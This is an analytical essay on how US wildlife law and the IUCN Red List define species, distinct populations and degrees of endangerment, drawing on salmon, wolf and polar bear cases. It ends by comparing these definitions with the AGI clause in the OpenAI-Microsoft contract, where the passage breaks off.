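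2. **Significance.** The population must matter to the species or subspecies to which it belongs. For example, it may live in an unusual setting, differ markedly in its genes, or be one whose loss would leave a significant gap in the range.
3. **Conservation status.** The agency treats the population as if it were a species and asks whether it is endangered or threatened.

In *Challenging the "Distinct Population Segment" Definition of Atlantic Salmon*, Sieger traces the Maine salmon case to an October 1993 petition to list Atlantic salmon throughout their historic range in the contiguous United States. Most of the original New England runs had already disappeared, and the agencies eventually concentrated on a group of rivers in Maine.

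Maine's salmon were considered discrete because they mostly returned to their home rivers and bred little with Canadian fish. Canada also managed its salmon differently, which supported treating the border as a dividing line. The Maine population was considered significant because its runs were among the last wild ones at the southern end of the species' North American range, and losing them would have moved that end north, out of the United States. Once the agencies treated the population as a species, they assessed its conservation status without counting the Atlantic salmon that still lived in many Canadian and European rivers. Few adults were returning to Maine's rivers, and the agencies listed the population as endangered in November 2000.

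The state and several businesses sued, arguing among other things that many years of stocking had left no distinct population to protect. A federal court upheld the listing in 2003.

Some steps in this process were not biological. A National Research Council committee had objected to the use of national borders because it saw no sound scientific reason for them. The agencies agreed that using borders was sometimes a matter of policy rather than science, but thought it reasonable for a national law to recognise them. They also kept the significance test, which the committee considered unnecessary, because the Senate had instructed them to list populations sparingly.

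The agencies also left the wording vague. They intended "markedly" and "significant" to have their ordinary meanings, and declined to write a complete list of what made a population significant, but promised to explain each decision in detail. They also declined to require complete isolation, because some accepted species occasionally interbreed with their relatives and would fail that test.

### Hatchery fish and the Alsea ruling

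The hardest dispute over Pacific salmon concerned hatcheries, which breed fish in tanks and release them to replace runs lost to dams or to increase the catch. By 1991, hatcheries produced most of the adult salmon in many north-western rivers. Counting those fish could make a run look safe when few salmon were surviving without hatcheries.

Waples thought listing decisions should focus on fish born in the wild. The Act aims to conserve ecosystems as well as species, and raising fish in a hatchery does not conserve their river. Hatcheries can also change the fish, since they favour those that do well in tanks. Waples therefore recommended excluding hatchery fish from an ESU unless there was a compelling reason to include them.

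NMFS treated coho on the Oregon coast slightly differently. It found that nine hatchery stocks belonged to the same ESU as the wild fish, but in August 1998 it listed only the naturally spawned fish. The agency, also known as NOAA Fisheries, later explained that it had adopted this practice to limit regulation. The Alsea Valley Alliance, a local group, sued with lawyers from the Pacific Legal Foundation, the property-rights group that favoured Mayr's concept.

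The group won in September 2001, when Hogan (2001), in *Alsea Valley Alliance v. Evans*, set the listing aside. Congress had allowed the agency to list a species, a subspecies or a distinct population segment, but nothing smaller. NMFS had decided that the hatchery and wild coho formed one segment, so it could not protect only part of it. The judge found it arbitrary that two genetically identical coho could swim side by side in a stream with only one of them protected. The wild fish were not a separate line either. Hatchery salmon could breed with wild ones in the river, and NMFS protected their offspring, which may have made up as much as 87% of the naturally spawning coho.

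The ruling was narrow. According to a NOAA Fisheries fact sheet, Hogan accepted the agency's use of the ESU to identify a distinct population segment. He ruled against NMFS because it had chosen a unit and then failed to follow that choice. He did not hold that hatchery fish must always belong to the same unit as wild ones, or that they are equally useful for conservation.

*Alsea Valley Alliance v. Evans and the Meaning of "Species"*, by Lewallen and Brooks, went further and called for a return to what Congress had intended. Brooks had represented the Alsea plaintiffs. The paper opened with the record 417,000 spring chinook that returned to the Columbia River in 2001. That figure is for a different species in a different river, and a large return does not show how many fish could sustain themselves without hatcheries.

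Environmental and fishing groups appealed, but the government did not. The Westerner's *Endangered Species Act (ESA)/Alsea Valley v. Daley* (2004) reported that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, dismissed their appeal in February 2004. The court ruled on procedural grounds and did not decide whether Hogan was right. By then the problem extended well beyond Oregon, and NMFS's *Endangered and Threatened Species* (2004) proposed new decisions for 27 units of salmon and steelhead, the sea-going form of rainbow trout.

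### The 2005 hatchery policy

Under a policy NMFS adopted in June 2005, a hatchery stock belonged to an ESU if it was no more genetically different from the local wild fish than populations within the ESU were from each other. If NMFS listed the ESU, it had to list those hatchery fish too, but it would judge the risk of extinction by how much the hatcheries helped or harmed self-sustaining wild populations. For threatened ESUs, it could also let people catch hatchery fish marked by a clipped fin.

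This gave the agency much of what it had sought in 1998. Hatchery and wild coho were legally the same "species", but NMFS did not have to give them equal weight when assessing the run or regulate them identically after listing them.

Both sides went to court. The Pacific Legal Foundation argued that NMFS had to count all the fish together, regardless of origin. The U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon (2007) rejected that argument, and Earthjustice's *Judge Upholds Endangered Species Protections for Wild Salmon* welcomed the decision on behalf of the groups defending the listings. In Washington State, the conservation group Trout Unlimited argued that hatchery fish should not be in the same unit as wild fish. It also objected that NMFS had moved upper Columbia steelhead from endangered to threatened, partly because of a hatchery programme. A district judge in Washington agreed with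 much of this and struck down the policy.

The Ninth Circuit reversed that decision in March 2009, in *Trout Unlimited v. Lohn*. It held that NMFS could put hatchery and wild fish in one unit, because scientists disagreed and the agency had evidence for its choice. It also rejected builders' claim that the Act required NMFS to treat the two equally when assessing a unit's status. So although NMFS could not list only part of a unit, it could treat hatchery and wild fish differently when deciding whether to list the whole unit.

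Relisting the Oregon coast coho took longer. NMFS declined to do so in 2006, relying on a state assessment that the run was likely to survive. Earthjustice's *Federal Judge Restores Endangered Species Act Protections for Oregon Coast Coho Salmon* describes the court ruling that overturned this decision because the agency had not used the best available science. NMFS listed the coho as threatened in February 2008, almost ten years after its first attempt.

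### What judges review

In these cases, judges were strictest when an agency went beyond the words of the Act or ignored strong evidence, and much more lenient when it had weighed conflicting evidence and explained its decision. Judges usually ask whether a decision was "arbitrary and capricious", so an agency's decision can stand even if the judge would have decided differently. NMFS had conceded in 1991 that the definition of "species" was partly a legal question for the courts, but it could expect some deference on that question too.

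This deference came from *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision under which judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. In 2007 the Ninth Circuit relied on it to uphold the 1996 policy in a case about the western gray squirrels of Washington State. The Fish and Wildlife Service had refused to list the squirrels because it considered them discrete but not significant.

The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a law means, though they can still defer to an agency's findings of fact. The Court did not reopen earlier decisions merely because they had relied on *Chevron*, so the 2007 ruling is still precedent in the western states. An agency defending the policy elsewhere would get less deference from the courts.

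The significance test looks most vulnerable to a new legal challenge. The Act's definition of "species" does not include the word "significant", and the agencies justified the test largely by citing a Senate report written a year after Congress enacted the definition's wording. They could answer, as Waples did, that "distinct" already means different as well as separate. That argument seems respectable, but a judge would no longer have to accept it merely because it was reasonable. The discreteness test is safer, since it is hard to see how an agency could protect a population without saying where it ends.

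The agencies have already used *Loper Bright* to rescind one of their own definitions. The Act forbids people to "harm" endangered wildlife, and for decades the agencies defined harm to include damaging habitat so badly that animals died or were injured. In July 2026 the Department of the Interior (2026) announced that it and the Department of Commerce had rescinded that definition because they had to follow the law's single best meaning. A week later the Fish and Wildlife Service ended the automatic extension of most endangered-species protections to newly listed threatened species, according to the National Law Review's *Trump Administration Issues Significant Final Revisions to Endangered Species Act Regulations* (2026). These changes affect the protections that follow a listing, not what can be listed. The U.S. Code still had the 1978 definition of "species" at the end of August.

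Reading the text more closely does not always favour weaker rules. In March 2026 a federal judge in California struck down four regulations that two administrations had written under the Act, after finding that they contradicted the statute (National Agricultural Law Center, *Federal Court Strikes Down 2019, 2024 ESA Regulations*, 2026).

An agency can also avoid applying the definition by not making listing decisions. The Center for Biological Diversity, which is suing the Fish and Wildlife Service, alleges in *Lawsuit Challenges Alleged Trump Policy Against Protecting Wildlife Under Endangered Species Act* (2026) that the agency has an unannounced policy of refusing to issue overdue listings. The group says the agency had protected three species in nearly two years, all under court order, compared with an average of 34 a year since 1973.

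## Wolves whose protection depended on their classification

Wolf biologists have disagreed about whether two North American species, the red wolf and the eastern wolf, exist at all, whereas nobody in the salmon cases doubted that coho were a species. The red wolf, a small wolf from the south-eastern United States, might lose its protection if it proved to be a cross between coyotes and gray wolves. In 2013 the government proposed to stop protecting the gray wolf in most of the country, partly because it had recognised the eastern wolf as a separate species.

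### The red wolf's mixed ancestry

By the 1960s, predator control and forest clearing had reduced red wolves to a small population in Texas and Louisiana, where they were breeding with coyotes that had spread from the west. The government listed the red wolf as endangered in 1967, under a forerunner of the Endangered Species Act. *Is the Red Wolf a Listable Unit Under the US Endangered Species Act?* (Waples, Kays and colleagues, 2018) describes the rescue that followed. The Fish and Wildlife Service caught more than 400 wild canids (members of the dog family), judged 42 of them to be pure red wolves, and founded a captive population with 14. Its staff chose mainly by appearance and calls, and had to decide what a red wolf was before geneticists had properly studied the question. The Service declared red wolves extinct in the wild in 1980 and began releasing captive-bred ones in North Carolina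 in 1987.

*Considering Pleistocene North American wolves and coyotes in the eastern Canis origin story* traces the hybrid theory to early DNA work by the geneticists Wayne and Jenks. Specialists in fossil skulls harshly criticised that work. In 2011 a team led by Bridgett vonHoldt compared DNA at more than 42,000 points and attributed over three-quarters of red wolf ancestry to coyotes and the rest to gray wolves. The team dated the mixing to between 287 and 430 years ago, after Europeans had reached the Americas.

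The team then sequenced whole genomes and looked for genetic variants that were missing from a reference group of gray wolves and coyotes (vonHoldt, Cahill and colleagues, 2016, *Whole-genome sequence analysis shows that two endemic species of North American wolf*). A species with a long separate history should have accumulated many of these variants. They made up about 4.4% of the variants in red wolves, less than the 5.1% in coyotes from outside the reference group. The team concluded that red wolves were recent hybrids.

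This test has a weakness. Inbreeding removes rare variants, and every living red wolf descends from about a dozen animals, so even an old species might have few variants of its own after such a bottleneck. In another analysis in the same paper, vonHoldt and colleagues estimated that red wolves had split from coyotes 55,000 to 117,000 years ago and had interbred heavily with them since. They thought this date might be too early because they had used a coyote from distant California for the comparison. Other scientists later treated the estimate as some of the best evidence that the red wolf was a species.

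Geneticists had disagreed in a similar way about older data. According to *Red Wolf (Canis rufus) Recovery*, supporters of the hybrid theory thought the coyote-like DNA in red wolves came from coyotes, while opponents thought both animals inherited it from a common ancestor. Neither side needed a political motive to reach its conclusion. vonHoldt and colleagues did not want red wolves to lose protection either, and argued that the Act should cover hybrids that fill the ecological role of the animals they replaced.

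### North Carolina's request to reclassify the wolves

In 2015 North Carolina's Wildlife Resources Commission asked the Fish and Wildlife Service to declare red wolves extinct in the wild in the state and end the reintroduction programme. The resolution, quoted in Washington Daily News' *Red wolves could be declared extinct in NC*, also asked the Service to "designate all wild canids other than foxes" on the Albemarle Peninsula as coyotes or hybrids. The commission stood to gain from this, because the animals would then have come under its own jurisdiction.

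The commission had some real grievances. Carolina Sportsman's *Commission wants USFWS to end red wolf program in NE North Carolina* lists interbreeding with coyotes, missed targets and 64 unauthorised releases on private land. National Geographic's *For World's Only Wild Red Wolves, a Fateful Decision* (2015) reported that the Service had tried to limit interbreeding by trapping and sterilising coyotes, and that the commission considered this futile.

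But calling every canid on the peninsula a coyote or a hybrid was not a biological finding. A study published the year before had used body measurements to classify animals already identified by DNA. The measurements correctly identified 98% of red wolves and 99% of coyotes, but only 13% of hybrids.

The commission complained mainly about interbreeding since the releases. That is a separate matter from how red wolves originated, because even an ancient species can disappear through interbreeding. Opponents of the programme also cited doubts about the animals' ancestry to argue that the restoration was flawed, according to the National Academies' *A Research Strategy to Examine the Taxonomy of the Red Wolf* (2020). The Animal Welfare Institute, which supports protection, says opponents had long argued that red wolves were hybrids. The 2016 genome study gave that argument much stronger scientific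 backing, whatever vonHoldt's team wanted.

### How the National Academies panel decided

In March 2018 Congress ordered the Fish and Wildlife Service to obtain an independent assessment of whether the red wolf was a valid species and the Mexican gray wolf a valid subspecies. The Service asked the National Academies, which advise the government on science, to convene a panel. The biologist Joseph Travis chaired it, according to Florida State University's *Red wolves, Mexican gray wolves are distinct species, subspecies*. The panel's task did not include assessing whether the Endangered Species Act should protect either wolf.

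The National Academies' *Evaluating the Taxonomic Status of the Mexican Gray Wolf and the Red Wolf* (2019) combined evidence from body form, behaviour, ecology and genetics rather than relying on a single species concept. It did not require complete reproductive isolation, since many accepted species have interbred with others. For the red wolf, the panel asked whether the historical animals were distinct, whether the living ones are, and whether the living ones descend from the historical ones.

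Only nine complete skulls survived from the period between the last ice age and 1917, and the main study used the six that came from adult males. Their measurements fell between those of wolves and coyotes, as those of known hybrids do. But coyotes had not yet reached the south-east when these animals lived, so the animals could not have been recent crosses. It was impossible to tell from the skulls alone whether they came from a long-established hybrid population or a species that was naturally intermediate in size.

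Living red wolves were easier to assess. They are larger than coyotes, live in packs as gray wolves do, and prefer to mate with each other when they can. In one survey of the peninsula, 9 of 180 canids were hybrids, fewer than the researchers' simulations predicted. The government's efforts to control interbreeding probably explain part of the difference.

Genetic distance did not provide a usable cut-off. FST, a common measure of how far two populations differ genetically, runs from 0 (no difference) to 1 (complete separation). It was 0.108 between coyotes and red wolves and 0.153 between coyotes and gray wolves. A survey of many organisms had found that biologists tended to recognise separate species above 0.35. Applied strictly, that threshold would make gray wolves and coyotes one species, although they are clearly separate.

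The panel also re-examined when the mixing happened, because a cross that people had caused by clearing forests and killing wolves might have a weaker claim to be a species. The 2011 study had dated the mixing to 140 to 180 generations ago, assuming two or three years per generation. Observations of wolves in Minnesota suggested about four and a half years, which moved the date back to roughly 600 to 800 years ago. The choice of generation length alone could therefore determine whether the mixing was dated before European colonisation, as in the revised estimate, or after it. The panel warned that even the revised date might be an average of very old shared ancestry and much more recent interbreeding.

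The panel then considered four classifications. It rejected "recent hybrid" because red wolves show signs of old, separate ancestry, "subspecies of coyote" because they differ from coyotes in size and behaviour, and "subspecies of gray wolf" because they are genetically closer to coyotes. It called the fourth, a distinct species possibly with a hybrid past, the most appropriate designation.

The link between living and historical red wolves was the weakest part of the case. Nobody had sequenced the full genome of a red wolf from before the coyotes arrived, and coyotes may have contributed 48 to 88% of the living animals' DNA since the two lineages split. The panel said only that the evidence was "compatible with" some descent from the historical wolves, and that older DNA could change its conclusion. It reasonably chose the best available label, but it did not prove that the others were wrong.

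The Mexican gray wolf was a simpler case. It is smaller than other gray wolves, lives in drier country and is the most genetically distinct subspecies in North America. The living animals descend directly from the last known wild ones, and the panel found no evidence of dog ancestry. The panel also noted that the arguments against recognising the subspecies depended on a definition few scientists accept.

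Supporters of protection made the panel's conclusion about the red wolf sound firmer than it was. Ben Prater of the conservation group Defenders of Wildlife said the study cemented the red wolf's status (Public News Service, 2019). The Animal Welfare Institute wrote that the findings confirmed that protection was warranted, but the panel had not considered that question.

The verdict still seems to have influenced North Carolina, whose Wildlife Resources Commission cited it in a later resolution, along with court injunctions restricting how the Fish and Wildlife Service could treat red wolves. The Wolf Conservation Center's *North Carolina Wildlife Agency Recommits to Red Wolf Recovery* (2024) reports that the commission reversed its 2015 position in December 2024 and told its staff to work with the Service. At the time, only 16 red wolves were known to survive in the wild.

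### Red wolf DNA in Gulf Coast coyotes

Since 2018, geneticists have found red wolf DNA in wild canids along the Gulf Coast, in the area where the government caught the founders of the captive population. *Reviving ghost alleles* (vonHoldt, Hinton and colleagues, 2022) estimated that red wolf ancestry made up 38 to 62% of the genomes of coyotes in south-western Louisiana. Some of these animals also carry genetic variants that the captive wolves lack, which may come from red wolves that left no descendants in captivity.

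vonHoldt, Macaire and Brzeski (2026), in *The paradoxical extinction*, propose using such animals in a breeding programme. Breeders would select for red wolf ancestry over several generations, both to recover lost variants and to reduce inbreeding among the roughly 280 captive wolves. vonHoldt, who led the studies that cast doubt on the red wolf, now describes it as a wolf species native to America.

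This work measures red wolf ancestry by comparison with captive red wolves, so it can show that Louisiana coyotes are related to red wolves, but it does not settle where red wolves came from or how old their lineage is. In 2020 the National Academies recommended sequencing DNA from animals that died before 1800, but at that time researchers had only small amounts of maternally inherited DNA from four such animals.

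### The eastern wolf and the 2013 proposal

The gray wolf's original listing covered the eastern United States. In 2012 scientists at the Fish and Wildlife Service published a study concluding that a different species, the eastern wolf, had lived around the Great Lakes and in 29 eastern states. If so, the government had listed the gray wolf in places where it had never lived. The Service also reasoned that gray wolves still occupied enough of their smaller, corrected range to no longer need protection. In 2013 it proposed to end their protection throughout the lower 48 states, except for the Mexican gray wolf.

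Ranchers who objected to wolf protection stood to gain, and the Service would have had far fewer wolves to manage. The eastern wolf gained nothing immediately. vonHoldt and colleagues complained that the Service had recognised a rare and threatened species but used that recognition only to remove another species from the list.

The Service commissioned an outside review of the science from a research centre at the University of California, Santa Barbara. UC Santa Barbara's *Panel Issues Report on Gray Wolf Science* says that the five reviewers unanimously found that the available science did not support the proposal well. They accepted that the proposal followed logically from the 2012 study, but considered that study preliminary and not widely accepted. Endangered Species Law and Policy's *Report Finds the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service Relied on Inadequate Science to Propose Delisting the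 Gray Wolf* notes that they did not reject the study entirely. Later genome research has supported the existence of a distinct eastern wolf. The Service was wrong to treat an unsettled question as settled, based on a study by its own scientists, when the wolves' protection depended on the answer.

People also argued about who should review the proposal. WildEarth Guardians' *Independent Peer Review Concludes Wolf Delisting Proposal Does Not Represent the Best Available Science* accused the Service of interfering in an earlier choice of reviewers, and the Santa Barbara centre chose the final panel without the Service. PBS SoCal's *Scientists Call B.S. -- Bad Science, That Is -- on Wolf Delisting* reports that one of the final reviewers came from the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, so that panel may also have been biased. The same problem could arise with the expert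 panel that is to verify any declaration of AGI under a 2025 agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft.

The Service never finalized the 2013 proposal. The 2016 genome study further weakened the case for it by finding only two species, gray wolves and coyotes, around the Great Lakes. That finding helped to keep gray wolves on the list but also implied that red wolves were hybrids, so conservationists who wanted both protected had reason to accept the paper's conclusion about gray wolves and dispute its conclusion about red wolves.

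### Hybrids under the Act

The Act defines "species" without mentioning hybrids, and from 1977 lawyers at the Department of the Interior advised that it did not protect them. By 1980, only males remained of the dusky seaside sparrow, a Florida bird. Biologists wanted to cross them with females of a related subspecies, but the Fish and Wildlife Service would not support the plan because the Act would not cover the offspring. The last dusky seaside sparrow died in 1987.

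The geneticist Stephen O'Brien and Ernst Mayr criticised this policy in *Science* in 1991. They argued that it made no sense for subspecies, which by definition can interbreed where they meet, though they still wanted to discourage crosses between full species. One of their examples was the Florida panther, a subspecies of puma. Some of the last panthers were partly descended from Latin American pumas that people had released in the Everglades, so they could have lost their protection under a strict rule against hybrids. The department's lawyers had withdrawn their opinions in December 1990, saying that the question was more biological than legal.

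In 1996 the Fish and Wildlife Service and the National Marine Fisheries Service proposed to protect animals of mixed parentage that closely resembled a listed species. They never adopted the policy, which left officials to decide case by case.

By then the Service was deliberately mixing Florida panthers with other pumas. Only about 20 to 30 of the panthers were left in the early 1990s, many with heart defects or other signs of inbreeding, so in 1995 the Service released eight female pumas from Texas among them. The population grew several-fold, and the government continued to protect the mixed descendants as Florida panthers.

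The panther is only a partial precedent for the red wolf, because pumas from Texas and Florida belong to the same species, whereas, if the 2019 panel was right, red wolves and coyotes are separate species. By O'Brien and Mayr's reasoning, interbreeding with coyotes would be less of an obstacle to protecting red wolves if they were a subspecies of coyote.

Waples and colleagues suggested a way to avoid this difficulty. They reviewed the competing theories of the red wolf's origin, including recent hybridisation, and concluded that red wolves would qualify as a distinct population segment under each. The Fish and Wildlife Service could therefore protect them without deciding whether they are a species. But it currently lists them as a species, so it would probably have to make a new listing decision, which opponents could challenge in court.

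## When a species counts as endangered

The Endangered Species Act protects a population only if the agencies find both that it counts as a "species" under the Act and that it is endangered or threatened. NOAA Fisheries' *Glossary* quotes the definitions of the last two terms. A species is endangered if it is "in danger of extinction", either everywhere it lives or in "a significant portion of its range". It is threatened if it is "likely to become an endangered species within the foreseeable future", again in all or a significant part of its range.

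The test is a standard rather than a rule, because Congress did not specify in the Act how likely extinction must be before a species is "in danger of" it, how much of a range is "significant", or how many years ahead are "foreseeable".

An endangered species receives the Act's main protections automatically, while a threatened one gets whatever the agency's regulations give it. Since 20 August 2026, the Fish and Wildlife Service has had to write those regulations separately for each newly threatened species. Beveridge & Diamond's *FWS Resurrects ESA Rules on Threatened Species Protections and Critical Habitat Exclusions* (2026) notes that the Service must consider the economic effects of these protections and has no deadline for issuing them. Cost can now affect how much protection a newly threatened species gets, though it still cannot affect whether a species is endangered or threatened.

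### The polar bear

The Fish and Wildlife Service listed the polar bear as threatened in May 2008. About 20,000 to 25,000 polar bears then still lived across most of the Arctic. But they hunt seals from sea ice, and government scientists projected that melting could eliminate about two-thirds of the bears by the middle of the century. The Service treated the next 45 years, about three polar bear generations, as the foreseeable future. Climate projections for those decades depended relatively little on future emissions.

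The Center for Biological Diversity sued to have the Service list the bear as endangered, while Alaska and several hunting groups sued to have it taken off the list. The category mattered because the Service can write special rules for threatened species but not for endangered ones. It had used this power to exempt activities outside Alaska, such as running a coal-fired power station, from the ban on incidentally harming polar bears.

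The Service argued that the Act plainly reserved the word "endangered" for species in imminent danger of extinction. In November 2010 Emmet Sullivan, a federal judge in Washington, DC, disagreed. He found nothing about imminence in the definition, called the phrase "in danger of extinction" ambiguous, and ordered the Service to explain how it understood it. Judges use "ambiguous" broadly, and the main difficulty here was vagueness. Everyone knew what extinction was, but not how close to it a species had to be to count as endangered.

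The Service answered in December 2010 that an endangered species is one "currently on the brink of extinction in the wild". It also described four situations in which it had usually called species endangered:

- A catastrophic threat made extinction imminent and certain.
- The species had always had a very small range and now faced a serious threat there.
- A once widespread species had fallen to critically low numbers or survived only in small areas.
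- The species was still fairly widespread but had suffered major losses that were continuing.

The Service concluded that the polar bear had not reached any of these points in 2008. Officials could compare a new case with the four descriptions, which made them more helpful than "on the brink", a phrase about as vague as "in danger". Sullivan accepted the explanation in June 2011.

Opponents of the listing appealed, and the federal appeals court in Washington upheld it in March 2013. One of their arguments was that 45 years was too long to be foreseeable, but the court found that the Service had justified the period. Sullivan had accepted "on the brink" under *Chevron* as a reasonable reading of the Act, and the appeals court did not have to decide whether it was the best one. A future challenger could therefore ask a judge to decide that question.

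### Failed definitions of "a significant portion of its range"

The agencies have had less success with the phrase "a significant portion of its range." In the 1990s the Fish and Wildlife Service declined to list the flat-tailed horned lizard, a desert species that was losing habitat to farms and towns. Its reading of the phrase effectively required a species to be in danger everywhere. The Ninth Circuit rejected this reading in 2001 because it made the words "or a significant portion" redundant. But the court also rejected listing a species just because it had lost some fixed percentage of its habitat, since a species with a very large range might lose much of it and remain safe.

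In 2007 the Interior Department's chief lawyer took another approach, issuing an opinion that the Service could protect a species in only the part of its range where it was at risk. The Service used the opinion to keep wolves protected in Wyoming while removing protection in Montana and Idaho. Two federal courts rejected the approach in 2010 because an agency cannot protect only part of the unit it lists, the same reason NMFS had lost the Oregon coast coho case. The department withdrew the opinion in 2011.

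Under a joint 2014 policy, a portion counted as significant only if losing the animals there would leave the whole species endangered or threatened. Federal judges in Arizona and California struck down this definition in 2017 and 2018, in cases about a pygmy owl and a population of sage grouse. They found that it had much the same defect as the reading in the lizard case. If part of a range is that important and the animals there are in danger of dying out, the whole species is already endangered or threatened, so the phrase again added almost nothing.

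Since then the agencies have decided case by case which portions are significant. In 2020 another court ruled that when they find a species threatened overall, they must also check whether it is endangered in a significant portion of its range. That case concerned the northern long-eared bat, which the Service reclassified as endangered in 2022.

The courts objected to definitions of "significant" that conflicted with the rest of the sentence, not to the word's vagueness. Leaving it undefined has been easier to defend, though it makes it hard for landowners and conservation groups to predict how a case will end.

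### The foreseeable future in 2026

The agencies first defined "foreseeable future" in a regulation in 2019. It extended only as far as they could "reasonably determine" that both the threats to a species and its responses to them were likely. In 2024 they changed the limit to how far ahead they could make "reasonably reliable predictions" about those threats and responses.

Environmental groups argued that the 2024 wording demanded too much certainty. In March 2026 the judge who struck down four other regulations under the Act left this one in place. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) concluded that the two versions "appear synonymous", since it would be hard to find an outcome likely without reliably predicting it. The order also discusses an earlier case about wolverines, which need deep snow for their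 birthing dens. Scientists could not say exactly why the snow mattered, but they could predict that wolverines would fail to breed without it.

The government had already proposed to return to the 2019 wording. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Administration Revises Endangered Species Act Regulations to Strengthen Certainty* says this would restore clarity to the definition. If the judge is right, the change would make little formal difference, although officials might still take it as a signal to look less far ahead.

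The agencies expected to submit a final rule by the end of October 2026. Reuters' *A timeline of Trump administration moves to weaken endangered species protections* (2026), which runs to 21 September, lists no final rule, and the 2024 wording still appears to be in force. No regulation defines "in danger of extinction" or "significant portion", so the agencies use past decisions and court rulings to apply those phrases.

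### The Red List's numerical criteria

IUCN's Red List uses numbers for much of the same job. Its three grades of risk are Vulnerable, Endangered and Critically Endangered, and IUCN calls species in any of them "threatened", a broader use of the word than in US law. There are five criteria:

- **A:** a large decline in the population, in the past or projected.
- **B:** a small range, together with signs of trouble such as fragmentation or continuing decline.
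- **C:** a small population that is still declining.
- **D:** a very small population, or for Vulnerable only, a tiny range that a single event could devastate.
- **E:** a calculated probability of extinction.

A species needs to meet only one criterion to qualify, and it gets the most serious grade that any criterion supports. So biologists don't have to agree on which criterion best measures extinction risk. A whale species may qualify because hunters killed most of its population, and a snail species because it lives on only one hillside. A drafter who cannot choose between definitions of AGI could similarly let any of several tests trigger a duty, although each extra test would add a chance of a false alarm.

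Criteria D and E have these thresholds:

| Grade | D: mature individuals | E: probability of extinction in the wild |
|---|---|---|
| Critically Endangered | Fewer than 50 | At least 50% within 10 years or three generations |
| Endangered | Fewer than 250 | At least 20% within 20 years or five generations |
| Vulnerable | Fewer than 1,000 | At least 10% within 100 years |

Where the table gives both years and generations, the longer period applies, up to 100 years. Mature individuals are those capable of reproducing, so most young animals do not count. IUCN chose the values after wide consultation and acknowledges that they have no formal justification, and a population does not change in any special way when it falls from 250 to 249.

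Assessors may have to apply precise thresholds to uncertain data. Under IUCN's guidelines, they can use estimates, projections and inferences as well as direct counts, and should give a plausible range along with their best estimate. If surveys put the population between 150 and 400 mature animals, the species could be either Endangered or Vulnerable under criterion D. The assessor has to choose one and explain why, with a "precautionary but realistic" attitude, which means neither waiting for strong proof of danger nor assuming the worst until someone disproves it. If the evidence is so poor that both Critically Endangered and Least Concern, the safest grade, are plausible, the assessor can classify the species as Data Deficient.

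IUCN's 2015 assessment of the polar bear estimated about a 70% chance that the population would fall by more than 30% over three generations, and only a small chance that it would fall by more than half. The threshold for Vulnerable under criterion A is 30%, and IUCN graded the bear Vulnerable. An assessor who required 95% confidence would not have graded it Vulnerable, even with the same threshold and data.

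### How 900 animals can move up a grade

Suppose a species has 900 mature animals in four isolated groups of 225, and their numbers are stable. It is Vulnerable under criterion D, because it has fewer than 1,000 mature animals. If taxonomists then decide that the groups are four separate species, each is Endangered, because it has fewer than 250, even though no animal has died and no threat has grown.

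The threat category depends on how taxonomists divide the animals into species. If they recognize three species of 300 animals each, all three remain Vulnerable. If they recognize four species of 620, 200, 40 and 40 animals, one is Vulnerable, one is Endangered and two are Critically Endangered.

Criterion E can also give the four groups higher grades when they are counted as separate species, so the effect is not just a result of the cut-offs in criterion D. Suppose each group of 225 has a 20% chance of dying out in any 20-year period, independently of the others, and that five generations take no longer than 20 years. As a separate species, each group would be Endangered. The chance that all four die out within 20 years is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%, which is too low for a single species made up of all four to count as Endangered under this criterion. Over a century, each group would have about a 67%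 chance of dying out, and all four together about 20%, which makes the single species Vulnerable. Real groups often face the same droughts and diseases, so the chance of losing all four would usually be higher.

The higher grades are therefore reasonable if there are four species, since losing one group would then mean losing a species. IUCN also avoids reporting the change as a decline in nature. Its guidelines class a grade change caused by reclassification as "non-genuine", and IUCN leaves such changes out of its index of extinction risk over time. But the four species keep their higher grades, so the incentive to split species remains.

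The Endangered Species Act has no threshold at 250 that the split could cross. If the animals were vertebrates, the government could protect one group as a distinct population segment before taxonomists called it a species. It could not do that for a butterfly or a plant, so the taxonomists' decision could matter more for those.

### Comparing the two systems

Red List grades are easier to predict than listings under the Act. Someone who knows that a species has 40 mature individuals can work out its grade, but nobody can tell from a count alone whether the species will be listed under the Act. Grades that rely on forecasts are harder to predict, but assessors still have to publish the criterion they used and their evidence for it.

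With numbers, people also know exactly what to argue about. An advocate whose species has 260 mature individuals could press for a stricter definition of "mature", or for recognising a second species. IUCN lets anyone challenge a grade, but only on the basis of the criteria. A Red List grade does not by itself impose any legal duty, so the stakes are lower than under a law that could stop a dam. The Red List's record is therefore limited evidence of how well numbers would withstand pressure in such a law.

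An official who wants to avoid protecting a species can read the Act's vague phrases narrowly, but delaying the decision may be easier. On 30 November 2026 the Fish and Wildlife Service proposed to protect six species, five of them as threatened. According to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Six Imperiled Species Proposed for Endangered Species Act Protections* (2026), the six had waited 14 to 19 years since conservation groups petitioned to protect them, although the Act requires a decision within one year. Nearly 70 other species were waiting for overdue final decisions on listing or habitat. Better definitions would not shorten these delays, which have more to do with money and political will.

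Politicians can also influence which species the agencies consider first. Reuters reports that President Trump ordered the Interior Department in September 2026 to determine whether gray wolves and Mexican wolves qualify for less protection or none.

*Conserving imperiled species* (Harris, Reid and colleagues, 2012) compared the two lists and found that about 40% of the US birds that IUCN considered threatened had no protection under the Act. For most of the other animal groups it examined, the share was over 80%. Delay and a shortage of funds would produce similar gaps, so these figures do not prove that the Act's wording is too demanding.

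The Act's flexibility helps most with cases its drafters did not foresee. Congress wrote the definitions in 1973 without climate change in mind, but the Service could apply them to a species that was still numerous but whose habitat was melting. IUCN has sometimes had to rewrite its criteria instead. In 1996 it graded the Atlantic cod as Vulnerable because the population had declined steeply, although many millions of cod remained. Fisheries scientists objected that managers often reduce a fish stock on purpose, to a level that can sustain a large catch. In 2001 IUCN raised the thresholds for declines whose causes are understood, reversible and no longer operating.

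## The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

In 2019, OpenAI and Microsoft signed a contract with a clause that excluded AGI from Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology. They had no court rulings to help them apply the term, whereas wildlife agencies have had fifty years of rulings on phrases such as "in danger of extinction". The companies revised the clause twice and dropped it in April 2026. OpenAI never declared that it had built AGI, so nobody had to apply the clause.

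### The Charter definition and the 2019 contract

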